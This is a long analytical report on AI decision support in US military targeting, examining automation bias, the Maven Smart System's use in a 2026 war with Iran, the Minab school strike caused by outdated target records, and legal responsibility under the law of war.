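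An article in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the harder people will find it to understand, so commanders may have to decide whether to follow plans whose reasoning they don't understand. This could happen, but commanders can check much of a plan without understanding how software found it. Officers can verify that the tankers arrive in time, that the plan obeys the rules of engagement and that it does not depend on the enemy standing still. They should hesitate when the plan's benefit depends on a prediction that nobody can check.

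### Rank, time pressure and fatigue

There is little evidence on how rank affects officers' trust in AI. Lushenko found only limited differences in trust between ranks, and the aircraft experiments did not include officers of different ranks. An officer's rank may have more effect on other people's trust than on the officer's own. Lushenko points out that leaders set the culture in which subordinates adopt technology, and that people may trust AI because they see others trusting it. If the chief of staff has praised the software, a junior planner could therefore accept a recommendation he would otherwise have questioned.

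Some experimental evidence suggests that people follow advice more under time pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time. But those rounds also hid more features and always came after the easier ones, so the study cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Following an adviser more can also be sensible when one's own information is poor, provided that the adviser's is better.

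None of these experiments tested tired people. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. Babick describes sailors who alternate six hours on watch with six hours off for weeks. Fatigue could make them accept advice because checking it takes effort, or reject it because they cannot take in anything new. A navy could test this by giving watch teams the same mix of right and wrong advice at the start and end of a long exercise.

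A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A planning tool that has worked well for months may therefore be most dangerous when conditions change, because its users have had little practice at catching mistakes. Planting occasional errors during training could give them that practice, but this shouldn't be done in live planning, where someone might act on one.

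### Loss of planning skill

It is reasonable to fear that officers will forget how to plan without AI, but no public experiment appears to have tested this by following a military staff before and after it adopted a planning tool. The decline of celestial navigation in the Navy shows that a skill can fade when technology replaces it, but planning is a broader skill, and officers still use part of it when they review machine-made plans.

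In medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. This suggests that unaided skill could begin to decline within months. However, the study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and spotting a growth on a screen is very different from planning a campaign.

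Staffs' thinking may also become less varied before their competence declines. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots; it’s worse human judgement* (2026) cites an Air Force Research Laboratory paper arguing that wide use of language models can make people think more alike. If several fleet staffs learned to plan from the same model, all could produce competent plans that miss the same alternative.

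Measuring either effect requires a record of how staffs performed before they had the software. A fleet could have several staffs plan the same problem by hand, have outside judges grade the plans without knowing who wrote them, and repeat the exercise with a similar problem each year. The first exercise would have to take place before AI drafts most of the plans in a headquarters.

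## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

When the United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, its forces used AI decision support on a far larger scale than any trial or experiment has. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, a US government-owned platform that the software company Palantir develops. It combines intelligence from many sources, helps staffs find targets and shows commanders ways to strike them. By September it had more than 100,000 users across the military, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

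### From drone video to strike options

Maven began in 2017 as a narrow Pentagon experiment in using computer vision, software that learns to recognize objects in images, to search drone footage. According to an explainer from Newsmax, analysts had to search the footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. Google was the first main contractor, but it did not renew the contract after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Palantir later took over.

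In new terrain and uncertain conditions, Project Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent. These figures come from a book on the program by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

Even a correct detection could contribute to a mistake. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm laborers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling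 the truth, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

The Maven Smart System put many kinds of data on one screen. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson as saying that more than 179 data feeds now flow into it. Newsmax describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed how the system turns an observed threat into a targeting task, weighs the available forces and presents a commander with options.

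Language models were added to Maven last and let people ask the system questions in ordinary language. When the war began, the model was Anthropic's Claude. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, Maven's older algorithms identified potential targets in satellite images and other data, while Claude helped planners sort the information and set priorities.

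| Part of the system | What it does | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Finds vehicles and other objects in satellite images, video and radar data | Takes a farm truck for a military one |
| Ordinary software | Puts the feeds on one map, stores target records and tracks the progress of each task | Shows an old record as if it were current |
| Language model | Summarizes text, answers questions and helps rank targets | Leaves a caveat out of a summary |

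The Pentagon does not appear to have published which part of Maven generates the options. A claim that "AI" chose a target is therefore hard to interpret. It could refer to a database search, a language model's ranking or a program that recognized a truck, and each would need a different test and correction.

The system has also spread well beyond targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the military now uses it for logistics, readiness and budget data, and that the Iran war showed the need for a clearer view of munitions stocks. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

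A single system keeps fuel and munitions data where planners can read it, but it may leave staff with fewer separate places to check a suspicious record. The military has lost more protection against bad records if the older systems had their own data than if they displayed the same data differently.

### What the strike figures count

Sources give four figures for the pace of the war. Newsmax reports the first, and Terrill reports the second, citing defense officials. Newsmax also reports the third, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. GZERO Media reports the fourth, citing Manson.

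| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets that US forces struck |
| Over 2,000 in the first 96 hours | Targets that officials say the military used Maven to identify and bomb |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | Targets in the US strike campaign |
| A rise from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day | Targets the system could process before and after it gained language models |

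The first two figures imply that the pace of strikes fell quickly. If US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in the first four days, they averaged about 330 a day over the next three days, which is already within the range CSIS gives for the later campaign. Many of the first day's targets probably came from lists that staffs had prepared before the war, so that day's total is weak evidence of how fast Maven can find new targets.

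Manson's figure of 5,000 is 10 to 17 times the later daily pace of strikes, and even the older rate of 1,000 is at least twice that pace. GZERO Media does not define "process", however. If it means preparing a target for a strike, the system was already fast enough without language models, and something else limited the campaign, such as aircraft, munitions or the number of targets worth attacking. But it may mean only that the software sorted a possible target for someone to examine, so dividing the number of strikes by the number of targets processed does not give the share of nominations that commanders approved.

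None of these figures measures accuracy, because a strike on the wrong building adds to the total just as a strike on the right one does. The first day's total includes the school in Minab. Planners call such figures measures of performance, and they have the same weakness as the body count in Vietnam.

As with the DASH tools, more output at the same error rate means more mistakes. With five times as many targets, the error rate would have to fall by four-fifths to keep the number of mistakes the same.

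To measure accuracy, investigators would need to randomly sample targets, including ones that officers rejected, and compare each target's file with independent evidence of what was there. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

### The Somalia comparison

Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, has tried to assess Maven by its consequences. With The Intercept, it published a study in November 2026 of US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, explains that the early models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. The study compares the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

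| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven, strikes killed an average of 0.39 civilians each. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike to 0.52.

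The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the strikes were independent events, chance alone could easily produce a rise of that size.

The study's main problem is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. The Intercept (2025) had reported that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting rules. These changes could explain the whole increase.

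Data collection may also have changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The second period includes most of 2019, so more thorough recording could account for part of the rise. Official figures are little help in checking this. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, although its internal documents recorded allegations of at least 18 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

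Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, which fairly answers claims that AI targeting is proven to protect civilians. But the figures do not show that Maven increased harm. It could even have made each strike safer than it would otherwise have been under the looser rules. Still, Maven could plausibly have raised the death toll, because one of the program's aims was to find more targets faster, and more strikes can kill more civilians even if each one is no more dangerous.

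The study also has limited bearing on Iran, since the 2017 software had no language model. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would have to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules, and they would need a record of which strikes used it. In March 2026 a military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. If that is true, even the Pentagon cannot make this comparison for past strikes.

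Asked about the study, a Palantir spokesperson called the company's technology critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply includes no figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), published the same day as the study, describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection. Palantir now has a commercial reason both to produce better evidence and to be selective about it.

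### "Accept, accept, accept"

The US military says that commanders always make the final decision. Manson does not directly dispute this, but says the process behind those decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify it. GZERO Media relays her account of an Army artillery targeter who was initially skeptical of the system but later came around to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

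Both accounts can be true. The targeter was accepting potential targets, which suggests that someone else would decide later whether to strike. If the officers who received a target from him examined the evidence afresh, his haste may have done little harm. If they assumed that he had already checked it, his click made the target look better supported than it was. A commander would still make the final decision, but might base it on a file that several people had approved without examining the evidence.

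This is one man's experience, and GZERO Media does not say that it happened in the Iran war or how many of the targets were wrong. His change of attitude fits the research finding that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems, but the experiments with Israeli personnel found no automation bias.

The military could settle whether reviewers actually check the software's targets by publishing how often they reject one and how long they spend on each. A low rejection rate would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the software is good or that nobody is checking. A better test would be to plant errors in an exercise to see whether reviewers catch them.

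In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues that commanders should have access to the intelligence behind their strikes so that they can question the choice of target themselves. The policy that a human makes the final decision does not guarantee this access or set a minimum time for the decision.

### Agents that look for targets

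In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a tool that uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps toward a goal without needing instructions for each one. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds.

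The Pentagon says humans will keep authority over targeting decisions. It also promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight to make sure the tool works and complies with American legal and ethical obligations. These safeguards are sensible, but the announcement, as Edwards reports it, gives no pass mark for the tests and no limit on how many options the agents may send. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

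With continuous scanning, an agent starts the work instead of a planner. A planner who asks Maven a question has a reason for asking and can compare the answer with what they expected. An agent can present a target that nobody was looking for, so the staff then has to work out whether it is real and why it matters to the campaign. The agents also determine how quickly options arrive, which may be faster than the staff can check them.

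As in DASH-2, checking could take up the time saved on drafting. A commander using Agent Network could limit the agents to a few options an hour and have them withhold any that lack a recent source. This would give up some of the speed the Pentagon advertises, but it might give the staff time to use its authority to refuse.

The Navy is likely to meet the same problem in its own headquarters. A July photograph in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) shows a Pentagon team teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build AI agents. The training was part of GenAI.mil, a separate set of general-purpose AI tools, but sailors who learn to automate office work may well want to automate planning too.

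### A different model behind the same screen

During the war, the Pentagon was preparing to remove Anthropic's language model from Maven. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar certain uses of its models associated with mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Vincent reports that the Pentagon rejected these terms and insisted that defense software be available for "all lawful purposes." After negotiations broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, and the company went to court.

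The Pentagon argues that elected governments and military law should determine what the armed forces may do, and that a commander cannot plan operations if a supplier can veto them. The argument for Anthropic's terms is that a use can be lawful before the technology is reliable enough for it, and that a company knows the limits of its own product. As reported, neither restriction would have stopped military staff from using Claude to sort targets for a human to decide on. The dispute was therefore about what the Pentagon might do with the model, and it does not show that either side thought the model was giving bad advice in Iran.

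By September 10, about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He said all of the Maven work had moved "months ago." The legal dispute was still open. Michael said a court in California had ruled in one case, and he expected a federal appeals court in Washington to decide the other within a month or two.

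Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He is a party to the dispute, and Vincent's report includes no test results to support him. Even if he is right, users can prefer a model that gives worse advice.

His stronger argument is that the Pentagon should never have depended on a single model, whoever made it. A staff that can switch suppliers can keep working if one withdraws, fails or falls behind. But switching has a drawback that comparing average accuracy does not reveal.

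Suppose a staff works with a model that makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. Of these, 80 involve outdated records, and the staff has learned to look for them and catches 72. It misses the 20 mistakes of other kinds, so 28 get through. A new model makes only 60 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, but 10 involve outdated records and 50 are of kinds the staff does not expect. The staff catches 9 of the 10 and misses all 50 of the others, so 51 get through. Although the new model is more accurate, the commander receives nearly twice as many bad recommendations until the staff learns what kinds of mistakes it makes.

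The numbers are invented, but models did differ in ways that matter to a commander in the Taiwan Strait wargame and Payne's simulated nuclear crises. The models in those games may not be the versions in Maven, and none of the games tested advice on real targets. Even so, a staff has reason to evaluate each new model afresh, because its predecessor's record is little guide to how far to trust it.

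A change of model can also be hard to notice, because the maps, menus and data feeds may look the same. Every recommendation should therefore list the name and version of the model that helped produce it. Before a switch, staffs could give both models the same past problems with known answers and study the cases where their answers differ. Staffs would also have to retest the standing instructions, since wording that restrained one model may not restrain another.

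Michael says that the leading model changes every month, maybe every week. If the Pentagon replaced its models at that pace, officers would barely learn one model's weaknesses before they had to learn another's. The Pentagon could instead update its models on a fixed schedule, though staffs would then sometimes use a model slightly behind the best.

Having several models gives officers one new check, because they can look more closely at targets that two models rank differently. Agreement is less informative because the models use the same target records, so both rankings can rely on a description that is years out of date.

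## The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military's record of the site still described it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. The building had once stood inside an IRGC naval compound, but a fence or wall had separated the two for about a decade. According to Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, no American targeting error this century has killed more children.

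### What is public, and who reports it

The Pentagon has not published its report, so almost everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials. It is fairly certain that the missiles were American. Bloomberg reports that some Pentagon personnel knew this within hours, and a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion by mid-March, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). According to Just Security, investigators outside government found footage of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door that day, and the United States is the only known operator of the missile in this war. Bloomberg reports two missiles, while Just Security describes three strikes, the last probably close by.

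Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, led the full investigation and gave Centcom a first version in April. Cohen's sources say Centcom let only a handful of officers see what service members had told the investigators. Other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and might have used that material to avoid a similar mistake. The sources also say nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation replaced that stage, and that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years.

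By October, the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to have released the report by early December, so the published findings are leaks that the report could still correct.

Death counts also differ. Amnesty International gives 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. The Bulgarian article *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* attributes the same numbers to the local prosecutor, so both may come from a single count. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths. A July letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175 deaths, including about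 120 children. The highest figure comes from Iranian state media, which initially reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

In November, however, Iran's Press TV put the death toll at 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). That is 14 fewer deaths than the first Iranian figure, and the number of children now matches Bloomberg's. The first reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how many adults died, and the figures imply roughly 30 to 55.

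### How the record became wrong

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. An earlier Straight Arrow News article, *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*, adds that the watchtowers were gone and that the site had three public entrances and a sports field. Bloomberg dates the completion of the walls and entrances to about 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people playing in the yard, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*.

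At least one American, an intelligence analyst, noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the military's main target database. It is unclear how explicit the note was. Bloomberg describes remarks about modifications to the site, while a July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) describes concerns about whether the building had been correctly assessed as part of a base. Either should have been enough to prompt a review, but the note never reached the people who developed targets.

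The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but no one corrected its entry.

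The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, after the walls, the pitch and the play markings had appeared. Its age would then not explain the mistake, because it should still have shown that the site had changed. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including the data on the IRGC base beside the school, was more than ten years old. The written entry may therefore have been older than the latest image, and nobody may have compared the two.

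### From the record to the launch

The Trump administration wanted an opening assault that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list. Analysts were updating target records before the war but did not finish. According to Aydogan, they began with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites for later. That order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but a building's use can also change, for example to a school, while its coordinates stay correct.

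CNN's sources say the databases contained warnings that some of these records were years old and "needed to be re-vetted," a phrase quoted in Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. LiFO reports that a site with such a warning could be added to the strike list only if a senior officer approved it. Senior commanders approved some of these sites anyway, and two of CNN's three sources say they did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

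The Minab site went into Maven with its old IRGC classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Bloomberg's sources do not explain why. The software may have ranked it highly, a planner may have asked for IRGC naval sites, or it may have come from an existing list. The last is quite likely, since Kaine's letter refers to preselected lists of verified targets. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials similarly describe a Centcom list that the United States has compiled over decades.

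Centcom officers created the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, according to the Oman Observer. The missiles apparently hit what Centcom had aimed them at, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped.

Several later checks could have caught the error. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally look at such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can have software compare old and new images if something seems odd. Military lawyers also examine the target list, and the military would have removed a building it knew was a school. But a lawyer reading a file about an IRGC facility has no reason to ask whether it is a school. Officers can also request vetting of the intelligence, but this is optional. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. No public account establishes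 whether anyone requested vetting or the image comparison for Minab.

The last step was the launch, and Tomahawks are usually launched from warships. Iran has publicly threatened two officers of the ship it blames, according to NDTV's *Will Find You*. But every failure that officials have described occurred before an order reached a ship. A crew given the coordinates of a fixed target has little way to discover that the building is a school.

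### Where Bloomberg and CNN agree and differ

Bloomberg's sources, who were directly involved in the investigation, describe an accumulation of smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. CNN's sources, who knew about the targeting decisions, put more weight on one of them.

| | Bloomberg's sources | CNN's sources |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Outdated, though changes had been visible for almost a decade | Outdated, like much of the intelligence for the first targets |
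| The 2019 note | In a system without a link to the main database | In a separate tool, and never passed up to decision-makers |
| Time pressure | The order for a huge first-day assault shortened the time for finalizing targets | Commanders were in a rush to provide targets |
| Warnings about old data | Some staff expected Maven to give them | The databases gave them, and senior commanders overrode them |
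| Civilian-harm staff at Centcom | Cut from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site | Cut from ten people to one |

The important difference between the accounts concerns the warnings. If the databases already warned of old data, it is odd that some staff were waiting for Maven to do so. Both accounts could still be true if they describe different people. Senior commanders may have seen the warnings and approved the targets, and junior staff may then have seen a list without warnings and assumed the software had found nothing wrong.

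Another possibility is that the site's classification passed from the database into Maven but the warning did not. CNN's sources say the warnings were in the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, but the published summaries do not name it. If that platform was Maven, the staff's expectation was reasonable and the failure was mainly one of command. If it was a separate system, the most important information in the record was lost in the link between the two. The Pentagon's investigators should be able to tell which happened, and that would determine whether the software or the approval procedure needs fixing first.

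The accounts agree most closely on the cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians whom the military had misidentified. About 200 people once did this work, according to ProPublica reporting summarized by Straight Arrow News. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom later refilled a few positions to help with the Iran campaign.

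Bloomberg's sources blame the missing review partly on these cuts and partly on a decision to leave the group out of planning. Even a full team would not have helped if nobody had shown it the target list. Civilian-harm reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists advice on civilian harm among the improvements that US forces had made in recent years, along with using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is a lawful military objective.

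### Palantir's reply

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

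The reply is probably right about who was supposed to maintain the records, but it doesn't settle whether Maven encouraged a false assumption. Maven shows so many sources on one screen that a user could easily believe it has also compared them. Bloomberg's sources could not explain why some Centcom staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It would have taken little effort to correct the assumption with a line beside each target stating when a person last confirmed its use and whether the software had checked that date.

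After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The functions have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The person did not say how many they caught, how many of their flags were false, or whether they would have flagged the Minab target. Palantir had the functions working within about seven months of the strike, which suggests that they were missing earlier mainly because nobody had required such checks.

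The new functions could also strengthen the habit that contributed to the strike, which was expecting Maven to find bad records. Staff were wrong to expect this before the functions were added. They now have some reason to, but Maven will still miss some bad records.

### Whether AI was to blame

Nothing in the public record supports the claim that software decided by itself to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. A former CIA director told NDTV's summit in November that he believed a human had decided with help from AI. A person can make the final decision and still rely too much on the software, so his statement does not refute the reports of overreliance, although NDTV presents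 it as a rejection of them.

AI did not create the false classification either. The site was a military compound when the United States first classified it, but nobody corrected the record after the site changed. The same kind of error happened long before Maven. In 1999, outdated maps and poor intelligence work led the CIA to give the military false targeting data, and an American airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three Chinese citizens, according to Straight Arrow News.

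Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a deeper look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Software could have done the same, but only if someone had used it for that check and given it access to the right data. Centcom did use AI, and the site still came through Maven as a recommended target. Albergotti also wrote, less than three weeks after the strike, that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. If CNN's later report is correct, the warnings gave them a reason to doubt it.

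According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If so, a language model was closely involved in choosing targets, but the figure is suspiciously close to the number of targets US forces struck that day. No public account traces the Minab recommendation to Claude.

The best-supported criticism of AI is that relying on it helped the error go unnoticed. Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into several minutes, according to people involved in the review. Officers presumably spent some of those hours reading the records, and one of them might have noticed the date on a record. Staff who expected Maven to flag old data also had less reason to look for it themselves. The aircraft identification experiments could not test this half of automation bias.

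Bloomberg's sources make this charge against "some personnel," and it is not public whether any of them handled the Minab record. Headlines such as the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* list AI first among the causes. The officials cite it alongside the compressed schedule, the gaps in the record and the staff cuts, and nobody has published a way to divide the blame among them.

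### Four changes that might have saved the school

Slower human review of the same database would have helped only if staff had used the extra time to look at something other than the record. The entry had passed several reviews over the years, before there was any rush. A reviewer who spent an hour on it instead of a minute would still have read that the building belonged to the IRGC.

If re-checking each flagged site against recent images took half an hour, 1,000 first-day targets would take 500 hours, or two and a half working days for 25 analysts. The half hour is an invented figure, but the estimate suggests that there was time for the checks, especially since the United States chose when to start the war. Finding the analysts may have been harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, described targeting to Bloomberg as a moribund career field, and said that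 even in 2017 he could barely find people for it, according to The Decoder. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

The case for adding a working staleness check to the same tool is weak if the check only measures the age of the intelligence. CNN reported that warnings about old intelligence existed and that commanders overrode them. Much of the first-day intelligence was more than ten years old, so an age warning would also have applied to many sites that had not changed and could not have singled out the school.

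A stricter version might have worked, in which Maven could not recommend a flagged site until someone attached a recent image and signed a statement of what it showed. A commander could still have overridden the rule, but the signature would have covered a particular building instead of a batch of old files. Palantir's new functions may be better still, since they check intelligence for contradictions as well as age. They would need access to a source that contradicts the record, in this case a recent image, a public listing or the analyst's note.

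Linking the databases would have put the 2019 note beside the target record almost seven years before the war. Analysts could then have corrected the record without a deadline, and the site might never have reached Maven. If they had not corrected it, the commander who approved the target would have seen a note about this particular site, which is harder to dismiss than a notice that the file is old.

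The main doubt is whether anyone would have acted on the note. Reviewers had already looked at the building several times without changing the entry, and a link can deliver a note to a queue that nobody reads. The link would have needed a rule that any analyst's report of a changed site suspends the target until someone resolves the report.

Civilian-harm reviewers map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. They would have been looking for schools, and this one appeared in business listings and had a playground visible from space. A review of the IRGC base next door could have found it even if nobody had questioned the record for the school building itself. Officials told Bloomberg it is unclear whether this would have been enough to raise questions about the site.

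At the same half hour per target, the full team of ten could have reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in 50 hours each, a little over a working week, if planners had provided the list in advance. The single remaining adviser could not have covered the list, because the work would have taken one person more than 12 weeks.

The evidence is strongest for linked databases, because it is known that the information existed and that planners didn't receive it because the link was missing. The civilian-harm review comes second because its success is less certain, but it doesn't depend on an analyst having noticed the change years earlier, so it could also catch errors that no database has recorded. Slower review would have helped if it had included a new image. An age warning alone would probably have made little difference.

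## Who answers for a strike that a machine recommended

By November 2026 a United Nations mission had accused the United States of a war crime at Minab, and the White House had rejected the accusation. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any punishment. In much of the argument, people confuse different kinds of responsibility. A state can owe compensation for a strike even if no one committed a crime, and an officer can be court-martialed for carelessness that no international court would try.

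### What the law requires before an attack

Under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, the principle of distinction limits attacks to military objectives. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Both conditions must hold at the time of the attack, so past military use does not make a building a military objective.

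The United States has ratified the Geneva Conventions but not the protocol, though it is still subject to the protocol's main targeting rules as customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding. Kumar (2026) writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the United States accepts the general rule on precautions as custom. Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, which has called for accountability over Minab, but Orenstein (2026), a retired Army lawyer, takes the same view of the protocol's precautions and its definition of a military objective in *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security analysis.

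Customary law leaves room for disagreement about honest mistakes. Orenstein explains that under the general rule the target must actually be a military objective, while the American version requires only a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is. A machine's recommendation matters mainly under the American version, because an officer might cite it to show that the belief was reasonable. If the software took a building's classification from an old database entry, however, its recommendation gives the officer no evidence beyond that entry.

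Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Orenstein points out that an officer who sincerely believed the Minab school was an unoccupied military building could have expected almost no civilian deaths and found the strike proportionate. Software that estimates casualties from the same mistaken record would also predict almost no civilian deaths, but would give a more precise number.

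Responsibility therefore depends mostly on the duty to take precautions. Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch notes that an attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Orenstein adds that planners of the later strikes on the school may have breached the duty of care if they knew the result of the first strike, or if nobody reassessed the target in between.

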